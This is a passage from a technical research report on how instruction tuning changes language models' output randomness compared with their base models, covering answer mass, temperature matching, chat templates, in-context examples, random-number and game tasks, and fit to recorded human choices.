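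Matching on the rescaled answers avoids these problems but discards the answer mass. A base model that gave A a probability of 0.006 and B 0.004 would have the same 60 to 40 split as the one above, although 99% of its probability was on other outputs. A study that sampled from this model would need about 100 draws for each usable answer.

### How much answer mass base models have

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, measured how much probability eight pairs of base and tuned models gave to valid answers. In one task, the model had to supply the colour of a marble drawn from a bag of, for example, 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The base models gave the two colours, including variants with a capital letter or a leading space, 30% to 54% of their probability, and the tuned models gave them 54% to 100%. In a second task,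 where the sentence ended just before a number drawn from a stated interval, the base models already gave the valid digits 82% to 96%, and two of the tuned models gave them less than their base models did.

Answer mass depends on both tuning and how tightly the sentence limits the next word. The tuned models also received an instruction that the base models did not, so part of their higher mass may come from the prompt. Lovering and colleagues consider a mass of 0.30 too low to tell whether a model has understood the task, and they interpret the split between the answers only when the mass is above about 0.75.

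Shapira and colleagues raised the answer mass by ending each prompt with the beginning of a JSON record with a blank for the decision. With looser endings, the base models' answer mass fell from about 90% to below 10%. The researchers also excluded a pair of models from a comparison if either model's average answer mass was below 80%. This filter removes unreliable measurements, but it may favour base models that, like Qwen's, had some indirect exposure to tuning and so differ less from their tuned versions.

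Rescaled probabilities can be uninformative when a model puts very little probability on the permitted answers. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted forecasts. Many models began by answering the quoted question. In eight of the nine models, all of them tuned, the median total probability on the permitted forecasts was below 0.4%. Rescaling still produced a forecast every time. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at separating passages the reader got right from those it got wrong (an AUC of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

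In a second test, though, the rescaled probabilities were informative. The same three models judged whether their own answers were true, and the answer mass was again tiny, with a median below one in ten million for "True" and "False" together. The rescaled share of "True" still separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.66 on exam questions and 0.86 on trivia. A low answer mass is a reason to check the rescaled shares against something else, such as the answers the model gives in a clearer format, but not enough reason to discard them.

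Tuning still reduces randomness when only the permitted answers are counted. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) computed the entropy over those answers, as a fraction of its maximum, for three pairs of models on three multiple-choice tests. Entropy was lower after tuning in all nine comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, it fell from 0.43 to 0.13 while accuracy stayed at about 72%. The smallest drop was from 0.19 to 0.17, for Llama 3.1 8B on school science questions.

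Their data also limit how much of this could be sharpening. On 1,200 commonsense questions, the base and tuned versions of Qwen chose the same answer at least 1,104 times. The two versions of Mistral 7B agreed at least 904 times, and accuracy rose from 57% to 69%, so tuning changed the top answer on between 12% and 25% of the questions. If each answer is a single token, changing the temperature cannot produce those changes.

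### Chat templates

Researchers often prompt each model in the format it was trained on, with plain text for the base model and a chat template for the tuned one. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, did this and removed any output that did not follow the task. This approach fairly reflects how people use the models, but it means the models differ in prompt format as well as training.

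The template alone can make a tuned model's responses less varied. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same requests with and without their templates, at a temperature of 1. The tasks included answering questions, completing stories and recommending books. The responses were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one set of story openings, the average difference in meaning between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's completions rose from 0.18 with the template to 0.37 without it.

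They also tried partial templates. Replacing the special tokens with meaningless strings restored little of the variety, and using plain "user" and "assistant" labels restored more, but the bare request produced the most variety. Next-token entropy was lower with the template throughout the first 50 tokens. Raising the temperature increased variety in both formats, but much less with the template.

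A researcher who gives only the tuned model a template will match the base model to a level of randomness that comes partly from the template. The size of this error in a bias test is unknown because Yun and colleagues measured the variety of longer texts, not the choice between two answers.

Giving both models the same plain prompt removes the difference in format, but it can also suppress some of the effects of tuning. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on instructions inside a template. With the template, the tuned model solved 39% of a set of school mathematics problems. With a bare prompt, it solved 24%, slightly fewer than the base model's 26%. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 31% with the template and 16% with a bare prompt, while the base model scored 18%. If a tuned model's bias score falls to the base model's level under a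 plain prompt, the tuning may have had no effect on the bias, or the prompt may not have elicited the tuned behaviour.

The same base model, trained on the same instructions without a template, scored 44% and 31% from bare prompts, and its output was about as varied as the first model's without a template. Researchers who train their own models can avoid the confound this way, but published models have already been trained with a template.

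The other option is to give both models the template, as Shapira and colleagues did in one of their checks on strategic games. Both models then read the same tokens, but the base model may never have learned what some of them mean. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) had to copy the internal representations of two or three template tokens from the tuned models, because the base models' own were still uninitialized. Such tokens could make a base model's answers more random or push it toward one answer for no meaningful reason. Role labels in ordinary words are safer, since a base model has seen many transcripts.

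None of these formats is neutral, so it is better to test both models in at least two of them and fit a separate temperature in each. If the tuned model scores 20 points higher than its temperature-matched base model in the template and 18 points higher in plain text, the format explains little of the difference. If it scores only 2 points higher in plain text, the researcher cannot attribute the 20-point difference to a changed preference without finding out what the template does.

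### Worked examples instead of tuning

Worked examples can show a base model that a question calls for an answer, as they did for base Mistral on the certainty test. The idea that such examples might replace tuning became prominent with Lin and colleagues in 2023. They generated answers from tuned models with greedy decoding, then checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. For Llama 2 7B, the base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", and the two models differed most at the start of the answer.

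A test that reads the choice from the first token therefore measures the models where their styles differ most. Their agreement later in the text is partly due to the method, because by then the base model was continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun.

Lin and colleagues then put general instructions and three examples of well-written answers before each question. On their own evaluation, base Mistral 7B with this prompt did better than its tuned version. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) later found a gap between base and tuned models on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. The base version of Llama 3 70B with the three examples scored 7.7 on the first question in each conversation, and the tuned version scored 9.0. Adding more good examples helped, but scores levelled off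 after 10 to 30.

They also found that much of the benefit came from the temperature. At a temperature of 0 and with a mild repetition penalty, a newer base Mistral 7B scored 6.6 with no examples and 7.0 with three. The tuned version scored about the same at every setting. Lowering a base model's temperature therefore makes it better at following instructions as well as less random. In a bias test with written answers, a temperature-matched base model might score higher simply because it now answers the question instead of drifting off topic. The exact log-odds rule from the earlier sections excludes this possibility only for rescaled single-token answers.

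Examples in the prompt can also reduce the variety of a base model's output without changing the temperature. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, sampled five answers to each of 434 controversial questions from Llama 2 7B and measured how many words the answers shared. The average overlap was 0.17 for the base model, 0.23 with Lin and colleagues' prompt, and 0.36 for the tuned model. By this measure, the examples account for about a third of the difference between the base and tuned models. Some of that difference may only reflect length, since the answers averaged 37, 203 and 412 words respectively, and longer answers are more likely to share common words.

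On a second set of questions, most of what the base model wrote and the tuned model left out was irrelevant or unhelpful. This material is another form of the third part of the entropy. A base model that sometimes produces a stray block of code can look more varied without being more undecided.

The content of the examples can itself introduce a bias. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave tuned models a placeholder example with the options "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3", ending in "Answer: C". Llama 2 70B Chat then gave C the highest first-token probability of any option about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked for a letter first. In a bias test, each position and letter should be the answer equally often across the examples, and the researcher should repeat the test with different sets of examples.

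Even when both models see the same balanced examples, the examples may affect them unequally. Sorensen and colleagues tested three pairs of models on tasks where the examples carry new information, such as a person's previous survey answers. The tuned model was significantly less accurate than the base model in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, it was more accurate in 8 of 24 and less accurate in 2. They suggest that tuning may create strong expectations that examples do not easily override. If so, a base model may infer from a few arbitrary choices what kind of person is choosing, while the tuned model ignores them.

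### First-token choices and written answers

First-token probabilities suit base models, which may never write a clear answer, but they can misrepresent tuned models, which often begin with a phrase such as "Sure" or decline to answer. Wang and colleagues checked whether the option letter with the highest first-token probability matched the option the model chose in its written answer. On opinion questions, the two differed 66% of the time for Llama 2 7B Chat and 13% for the 70B version. On MMLU, they differed 51% of the time for the smaller model, whose accuracy was 41% by written answer and 35% by first token.

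Written answers were also less sensitive to the order of the options for five of the six models. Part of this stability is probably due to refusals, because a model that declines to give an opinion will do so however the options are ordered. *Look at the Text* (2024) supports the general finding, reporting that written answers are more robust to changes in the prompt when the two methods disagree, and about equally robust when they agree.

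When a model reasons before it answers, first-token entropy is a poor basis for matching. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the tuned version of Gemma4-31B began its solutions to school mathematics problems with the same token 99.5% of the time, while the base model's openings varied much more. Forcing the tuned model to use less likely openings, down to its 20th choice, hardly changed its accuracy, so its near-certainty was about how to begin rather than about the result. Matching its first-token entropy would require an extremely low temperature for the base model, even if both models were equally undecided about the answer. Researchers should instead sample many complete responses from each model and match the entropy of the final choices.

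An evaluator still has to extract the choice from the text. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends removing the options, letting the model answer freely and using a second model to compare the answer with a reference, because models can often pick the right option in popular benchmarks without seeing the question. The certainty and decoy tests have to keep the options, since they measure how the model chooses between them. A second model can still be used, but it would match the answer to one of the listed options instead of a reference.

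Another remedy is to write the start of the model's reply so that a permitted answer has to come next. Guo and colleagues began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". The median answer mass rose above one half in all nine models, and the average AUC of the three Qwen3 models rose from 0.49 to 0.62. The wording seemed to matter little, since "Number:" did just as well. A base model can be given the same opening in plain text, so this is one of the few remedies that work for both base and tuned models.

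First-token mass needs checking against the tokenizer, however. Some of the models' tokenizers split each number into a space and a digit, so all five forecasts began with the same token, and their first-token mass could be close to 1 whichever forecast the model favoured. Two of the chat templates left out a space before the answer, and the most probable next token was often just that space. A base and a tuned model normally share a tokenizer, but if their prompts end differently, such a fault can affect only one of them and look like an effect of tuning.

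Constraining the answer also forces a choice the model might not have made. Lake and colleagues sorted answers to the controversial questions and found that the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the tuned model presented both sides much more often. A forced answer would show which way the tuned model leans but hide that tuning had mainly taught it not to choose.

Dropping refusals and two-sided answers from written responses causes a similar problem. For example, a tuned model might pick the target and the alternative half the time each in the neutral version. In the bias-inducing version, it might still pick the target half the time, but pick the alternative a quarter of the time and decline to choose in the remaining quarter. After the refusals are dropped, the target's share is 67%, which gives a bias score of 17 points even though the model chose the target no more often than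 before. Counting refusals as a separate outcome shows that the score comes from the model declining to choose.

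## Randomness and variety when entropy is taken into account

Some tasks require randomness, such as picking a random number or hiding from an opponent. Base models do better than tuned models on several of these tasks, and people often use this to argue that tuning has a downside. To use these results as evidence about sharpening, we also need to know whether the base model keeps its advantage when the two models are equally random, and whether its extra variety consists of usable answers rather than failures to do the task.

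The argument began in 2022, when a pseudonymous writer, janus, published *Mysteries of mode collapse* on LessWrong. The post showed DaVinci-002 giving nearly the same answer each time to questions that the original DaVinci answered in many ways. Janus at first attributed this to RLHF, but OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model, and janus added a correction. A 2023 reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that the examples did not reproduce in DaVinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and that RLHF models were sometimes more random than base models. The dispute was about which kind of training reduced variety, and it left open whether a lower temperature could produce the same reduction.

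### Random numbers, games and poems

The most direct comparison is by West and Potts. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model at two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions of each. One was Meta's Instruct model, and the other three came from the Tülu 3 recipe: a model with SFT only, one with DPO, and the finished model.

Each model first gave 1,500 valid answers to a request for a random integer from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were not perfectly uniform, but the tuned models' chi-squared statistics, which grow as the counts move away from equal shares, were roughly ten times as large or more. The tuned models gave "7" far too often, as people do, and Meta's Instruct model gave it most of the time. The SFT model was the least extreme of the four tuned models.

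The base models also answered "7" most often, but by a much smaller margin, as the sharpening hypothesis predicts. If a base model gives "7" a probability of 15% and each of the other ten numbers 8.5%, sampling it at a temperature of 0.25 raises "7" to 49%. The fact that base and tuned models both favour "7" is therefore no reason to think that raters passed on their own liking for the number.

West and Potts then asked the models for ten random numbers at once. All the models came closer to uniform, and at 70B three of the four tuned models were more uniform than the base model. But avoiding repeats also spreads numbers evenly without making them random, and the tuned models did this. The most common number of repeats in their lists was zero, compared with three in truly random lists and in those of both base models. Only about one in 650 truly random lists of this kind has no repeats.

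This result is harder to explain by sharpening. With the probabilities in the example above and independent draws, a list of ten would contain 3.3 repeats on average at T = 1 and 4.9 at T = 0.25, because the most likely number is drawn more often. Lowering the temperature therefore adds repeats, whereas the tuned models avoid them. Sharpening could reduce repeats only if the base model were already less likely to choose numbers it had just used, by too little to show in its counts. Avoiding repeats is another human habit, and the example answers may have been enough to teach it without rater-bias transfer, since the SFT models also avoided repeats and were trained without preference data.

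In the two games, the models played against a program that could read their move probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, which ran for 500 games of ten rounds each, the program played the move that beat the model's most probable move. In hide-and-seek, it searched the model's most probable hiding place. The table gives the net scores (percentage of wins minus percentage of losses) and the chi-squared values for the lists. A perfectly random player would average 0 in rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 in hide-and-seek.

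| Measure | Base | Tülu SFT | Tülu DPO | Full Tülu 3 | Meta Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-number lists, chi-squared, 8B | 13.9 | 52.3 | 100.8 | 129.1 | 115.1 |
| Ten-number lists, chi-squared, 70B | 29.2 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 43.6 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 | −36.9 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 | −50.1 |
| Hide-and-seek, 8B | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 | −13.0 |
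| Hide-and-seek, 70B | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 | −38.0 |

The base model had the best score in both games at both sizes, so its extra randomness is useful here. But the scores don't distinguish sharpening from other causes of predictability. In hide-and-seek, the model loses whenever it picks its most probable spot, so its loss rate is roughly the average probability of that spot. The 8B base model lost 33% of the time and the full Tülu 3 model lost 78%. If the other six hiding places were equally likely, lowering the base model's temperature to about 0.36 would raise its loss rate to 78%. A temperature-matched base model would score about as badly as the tuned model almost by definition, because the score and the entropy both measure how concentrated the choices are.

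A more informative pattern in rock-paper-scissors is that the tuned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models were about equally predictable after wins and losses, and slightly less predictable after ties. Sharpening would normally enlarge a base model's pattern rather than replace it with a different one, although an average over many rounds can change sign with temperature, as in the earlier worked cases.

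West and Potts tested poetry only with the 70B models. They asked for four-line poems on everyday topics and ran contests on four of those topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones). Each contest had five poems from the base model, five from Meta's Instruct model and five from the full Tülu 3 model. People made 720 comparisons between random pairs of poems, judging which was more original, which was more pleasant or which they preferred. The base model wrote the poem ranked most original in all four contests, but never the one ranked most pleasant. It wrote the most preferred poem in one contest, but the median preference rank of its poems was 10.5 out of 15.

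The printed poems show how narrow a tuned model's output can be. All five of the Instruct model's poems about sleep begin with the word "Softly", and three of its five about coffee begin with the same line, "Rich aroma fills the air". Raters evidently saw the base model's poems as different in kind, so their variety was not just noise. But there were only four contests, and choosing a single winner favours a model whose poems vary widely over one whose poems are all about equally good. Nobody entered base-model poems written at a lower temperature, so the contests do not show how much of the originality depends on high entropy.

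Preference ranks correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). This fits the idea from *Verbalized Sampling* that raters reward familiar text. If the people who supply preference data have similar tastes, tuning would favour pleasant poems, and sharpening would be a side effect.

### How West and Potts adjusted for entropy

West and Potts tested whether the base models picked better random numbers simply because their distributions had higher entropy, using the single-number task and the 8B models. They sampled each model at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 and computed the entropy of the next token after the prompt. For each tuned model, they took the lowest of these temperatures at which its entropy was at least as high as the base model's. At that temperature, every tuned model's numbers were still further from uniform than the base model's.

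Because the temperatures were half a unit apart, the adjustment often overshot, leaving the tuned model with considerably more entropy than the base model. The extra entropy should have helped the tuned models, so it does not weaken the result. The larger problem is that West and Potts measured entropy over the whole vocabulary, which included text that was not a number from 0 to 10. The entropy decomposition in the previous section isolates this confound. West and Potts conclude that the higher temperatures pushed probability outside the valid answers instead of spreading it more evenly among them.

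A tuned model that differs from its base model only by sharpening can fail this test. Take the base model that gives "7" a probability of 15% and each other number 8.5%, with an entropy of 2.38 nats. Suppose tuning sharpens this choice as much as a temperature of 0.125 would, raising "7" to about 90%, and the tuned model also spreads a total of 0.1% evenly over 10,000 irrelevant tokens.

At T = 1.5 the tuned model's total entropy is 2.83 nats, more than the base model's, so the procedure would stop there. But more than half of that entropy comes from the irrelevant tokens, which now have 13% of the probability. Among the valid answers, "7" still has 67%. Undoing the sharpening would take a temperature of 8, at which fewer than 1% of the model's answers would be valid numbers. At the temperature the procedure chose, the tuned model would still be less uniform than the base model despite its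 higher entropy, and a reader might wrongly conclude that tuning had done more than sharpen the distribution.

The adjustment shows that a user cannot get the base model's randomness back by turning up the tuned model's temperature. It leaves the sharpening hypothesis open, because West and Potts never sampled the base model at a lower temperature. This would be easy with an open model, by applying the matching method described earlier to the probabilities of the eleven numbers. If tuning only sharpened the choice, all eleven numbers would be ranked by probability in the same order in both models, beyond "7" being at the top of each.

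### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* provides good evidence that when a tuned model gives the same number every time, the cause isn't a failure to understand what a random choice involves. In one task, the prompt told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. GPT-4o answered A in all 200 separate calls at temperature 1, and when the percentages were reversed, it answered B every time. But when asked to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave the right percentages.

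The error measure was total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Over five target distributions, the error averaged 0.52 when GPT-4o gave one answer per call and 0.03 when it wrote a list of 20 answers or stated the probabilities. Ten separately generated lists for the same task had their items in almost exactly the same order, so they were not random samples. The model seems to have composed each list to have the right proportions. The tuned Llama models in West and Potts's study may have done something similar when they wrote ten numbers without repeats.

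The same tasks separate base models from tuned ones. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models were far from perfect, and every one of them failed on both of the uneven five-option targets. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised, with no RLHF, so its increase supports the 2023 reply's view that RLHF is not necessary for the collapse. (In OLMo 2, however, the error grew at every training stage, including the later ones.)

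The base models had seen three worked examples in their prompts, while the tuned models had a chat template and no examples. To remove this difference, the researchers gave both versions of Qwen the base model's prompt. The tuned model's error fell from 0.54 to 0.46, so the format accounts for about a quarter of the gap. They also scaled the change that tuning had made to the model's weights. The error was 0.29 with half of the change and 0.52 with 1.25 times the change. At 1.25 times, the most probable answer had an average probability of 95%, compared with 59% in the base model.

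Much of this looks like sharpening. Whenever one option had the largest target share, GPT-4o chose it in at least 98% of calls, as very low-temperature sampling from the correct distribution would. With the 14-nat gap mentioned earlier, restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

But the tuned models did not all favour the option with the largest share. One target gave 40% each to 1 and 5, 10% each to 2 and 4, and nothing to 3. A model that answered only 1 or 5 could have an error of at most 0.6, and the tuned Mistral's error was 0.73, so it must sometimes have given answers that the prompt had made rare or forbidden. The base model's error was 0.37, so sharpening could still explain this if the base model favoured the same wrong answers. Settling the question would require comparing the two models' probabilities.

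Newer tuned models differ widely in how varied their answers are. Asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in all 200 calls and Gemini 3 Flash gave 42 in 91% of them. GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time, and its answers covered 59 of the 100 numbers. Tuning therefore does not always cause severe collapse, although nobody can tell how much it changed each of these models without their base versions.

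### Raising the temperature to restore variety

If a tuned model were only a sharpened base model, a high enough temperature would restore the base model's distribution over the permitted answers. In practice, the model stops giving permitted answers before the temperature gets that high. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) measured this in twelve models from four families. The paper calls its starting models "base" models, but they include Gemma-3-it, Llama-3.2-Instruct and GPT-OSS, which this report counts as tuned. Its temperature sweep therefore shows how temperature affects mostly tuned models, not how a base model compares with its tuned version.

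They asked for one random number at a time from a stated distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a given mean, using 36 prompts and seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. For most models, the share of valid numbers hardly changed up to a temperature of 1.5 and then fell sharply. At T = 3, the top of the range that West and Potts used, no model gave a valid number more than 30% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B went from 99% valid at T = 1 to 78% at 1.5 and 18% at 2.

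Raising the temperature made the valid numbers somewhat more accurate in the larger models. For Qwen3-14B, the error (the Wasserstein distance divided by the width of the target distribution) fell from 0.25 at T = 1 to 0.21 at T = 3. After fine-tuning on examples of random sampling, its error at T = 1 was 0.10 to 0.12, and nearly all its answers were valid. The comparison also favored temperature adjustment unfairly, because Baldelli and colleagues chose the best setting for each prompt after seeing the results. Even then, ten of the twelve models did worse than their fine-tuned versions.

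Lowering the temperature can also reduce the share of valid answers. The smallest Llama model gave a valid number 53% of the time at T = 1 but only 9% at T = 0.5, presumably because its most probable reply was not a bare number. A study that lowers a base model's temperature should therefore report the share of valid answers.

Changing the prompt can add more variety than raising the temperature. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested GPT-4o on 100 opinion questions from Pew surveys, with the model playing 100 different Americans. Its answers were far less varied than the public's, with an average error of 0.46. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the error by only 0.016 on a subset of 13 questions. Varying the question's wording and the order of the options between calls reduced it by 0.10 over the full set. The prompt changes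 also added about six times as much entropy as the higher temperature, so the two methods reduced the error by similar amounts per nat of added entropy.

Some of the variety added by the new prompts was meaningful. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans followed the real differences more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68 over 25 questions. If the prompts had only made the answers noisier, those differences should have become harder to see.

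Greater variety does not guarantee better answers. Baldelli and colleagues used NoveltyBench, which draws ten replies to each request, counts how many are meaningfully different, and gives credit for quality only to replies that add something new. Fine-tuning on exact probability targets raised GPT-OSS-20B's count of different replies from 5.1 to 8.6, but its quality-weighted score fell from 3.8 to 2.2. The same training raised Qwen3-14B's quality-weighted score from 3.4 to 4.1. The score improved for eight of the twelve models, so the extra variety was often useful, but the count of different replies alone would not have shown which models benefited.

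### Differences between simulated people

Psychologists who want to use language models in place of human subjects need the simulated people to differ from one another in stable ways, as real people do, and not just answer erratically. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to measure this with two tasks from research on people. In one, 150 simulated subjects twice named the colour they associated with each of 199 words. In the other, the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, and a statistical model estimated whether the simulated population held more than one concept of each.

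In the colour task, no model came near the human score of 15.8. In the similarity task, only a few models without preference tuning reached the human level. Models with preference tuning generally scored lower than their counterparts in both tasks, although the Gemma models were a partial exception.

These results provide little evidence about base models because nearly all the comparisons were between an instruction-tuned model and a preference-tuned one. The only base model, Llama 2 7B, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of both tasks. In several of the remaining pairs, the two models were also tuned separately from the same base model, rather than one being tuned from the other. For instance, Zephyr had preference tuning and Mistral-Instruct did not, but Zephyr's developers did not start from Mistral-Instruct, so the two may also differ in their SFT data.

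The colour measure is meant to separate stable differences from noise. For each subject, it takes the distance between that subject's two colours and subtracts the average distance between different subjects' colours. It then divides these differences by √2 and averages their absolute values. If everyone shares the same uncertain association, the two distances should be equal on average, but noise does not cancel because the formula averages absolute values.

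If 150 identical subjects each picked red or blue at random, and the two colours were 40 units apart, each subject's own two answers would be either 0 or 40 units apart, while the average distance between subjects would be 20. Each subject's own distance would therefore differ from that average by 20, giving a score of 14.1, close to the human one, even though the subjects are identical. A model that always answered red would score 0. A lower score after preference tuning could therefore mean that the model lost distinct points of view or just that it became less random, and a temperature-matched comparison would be needed to tell which.

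The effects of the prompts raise the same doubt. Murthy and colleagues tried raising the temperature to 1.5 and 2.0, and prompting with descriptions of imaginary people, unrelated text, or unrelated text with its words scrambled. Changing the prompt increased the colour score about three times as much as raising the temperature did (regression coefficients of 0.29 and 0.09). But the unrelated and scrambled text increased variety more than the descriptions did. If the models had been expressing human-like differences, the descriptions should have increased variety the most.

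### Variety at the cost of quality

Irrelevant text can be mistaken for variety, so a comparison should measure quality as well. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) reports both measures for the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. It examines when it helps to sample many answers and return the most typical one, which can help only if the answers differ.

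They drew eight answers at temperature 1 to each of 120 open-ended requests and used a second model to group the answers by meaning. For the typical request, the largest group contained 38% of the base model's answers and 97% of the tuned model's. When they asked the tuned model "Should I buy a horse?" 64 times, every answer opened the same way and only the list of things to consider varied. The measure counts such answers as the same, so it probably exaggerates how similar their content is.

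The base model's variety came with lower quality on a separate set of 40 requests, where GPT-4o mini rated its answers 5.5 out of 10 on average and the tuned model's 7.8. Choosing the most typical of the base model's eight answers raised its average to 6.2, still well below that of a single answer from the tuned model. This improvement suggests that some of the eight answers were simply poor. The base model was also much less varied on these 40 requests than on the other 120, with 75% of its answers in the largest group, so the size of the difference in variety depends heavily on the requests.

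Ahmed and Elafifi point out that the base model received each request as plain text to continue, while the tuned model received it in its chat template. They also point out that the judge may have marked the base model down for style. The 2.2-point gap is therefore an upper limit on the difference in content.

Changing the temperature is a cleaner test because the model stays the same and only the sampling changes. Raising the tuned model's temperature from 1 to 1.5 made its answers more varied but reduced their average quality by 0.8 points. The setting that cuts off improbable tokens also rose slightly, from 0.95 to 0.98, which may explain a little of the loss. Selecting the most typical answer recovered about 0.2 points, but the result was still 0.6 points worse than a single answer at temperature 1.

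Ahmed and Elafifi did not test the base model at lower temperatures. Zhao and colleagues had found that base Mistral followed instructions much better at a temperature of 0, so a lower temperature might also have improved base Qwen's answers while reducing their variety. If its answers matched the tuned model's in quality only once they were just as similar to each other, the extra variety at T = 1 would have consisted largely of poor answers. If they reached that quality while still differing in meaning, tuning would have removed variety worth keeping.

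## Predicting recorded human choices

Besides running bias tests, researchers compare models' predictions with choices that people made in real experiments. In two large studies from 2026, base models predicted people's choices better than tuned models in most comparisons. Randomness could be part of the reason. People are inconsistent, so a model that gives nearly all its probability to one answer will predict them badly even if most people choose that answer. How much this matters depends on how the predictions are scored.

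### Which measures temperature can change

Accuracy is the share of people's choices that match the model's most probable answer. Temperature does not change the ranking of single-token answers, so it cannot change accuracy. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average surprisal of people's choices under the model, and a lower value means a better fit. It depends on the exact probabilities and rises steeply when people choose an answer to which the model assigned a very low probability. Pearson correlation measures the strength of the linear relationship between the model's probabilities and people's choices. Temperature changes probabilities by unequal amounts, so it changes the correlation somewhat.

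Suppose that on four two-option questions, 30%, 60%, 70% and 80% of people choose the first option, and a model at T = 1 gives that option probabilities of 40%, 55%, 75% and 90%.

| Temperature | Accuracy | NLL (nats) | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 1.11 | 0.98 |

A model that gave both options 50% on every question would have an NLL of 0.69. At a temperature of 0.5 or below, the model in the table has a worse NLL than that, although its top answer still matches 70% of people's choices and its correlation has improved.

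Sharpening can also lower the correlation. If the human shares are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% and the model gives 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation is 1, and lowering T to 0.25 reduces it to 0.87. In unusual cases the correlation changes sign. With human shares of 10%, 90% and 40% and model probabilities of 5%, 45% and 55%, it is 0.65 at T = 1 and approaches −0.14 as T falls to 0.

Measures that use only the ranking of the questions avoid this problem when there are two options. *Lev-3B* (2026), a paper on a model for classifying computer logs, notes that temperature cannot change accuracy or AUC in two-option tasks. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) confirms this with saved yes-or-no logits from two tuned models that judged whether one thing directly causes another. Rescaling the logits changed none of the verdicts and barely changed the AUC. But for one of the models,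 Gemma-31B, a higher temperature reduced the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

Temperature can have a large effect on measures of fit. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), a score for how well two tuned models matched survey answers rose from 0.39 at a temperature of 0 to 0.53 at a temperature of 2, although the models' top answers stayed the same. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature worsened the match to human survey responses with every prompting method it tried. Language models can also predict reading times from how surprising each word is, and *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (2023) found that rescaling the probabilities improved one measure of fit by up to 89%. If a base model fits people better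 than its tuned version on such a measure, temperature may therefore explain some or all of the difference.

### Psych-201

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled Psych-201, a data set of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments. It holds about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, in tasks ranging from choosing between lotteries to deciding whether a string of letters is an English word. Each transcript gives the instructions and then everything one participant saw and did, in order. The researchers run a model on the transcript and record the probability it assigns to each of the participant's responses, given everything that came before.

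They compared base and tuned models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families on participants set aside for testing. For each experiment they calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two models' average NLL divided by the standard deviation, which is positive when the tuned model fits people less well. The average d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models with added vision. These averages are all below 0.2, the conventional value for a small effect, but the base model did better in almost every direct comparison.

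The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average d rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models' fit improved. Newer tuning may change preferences more or make the models more confident, and both affect NLL.

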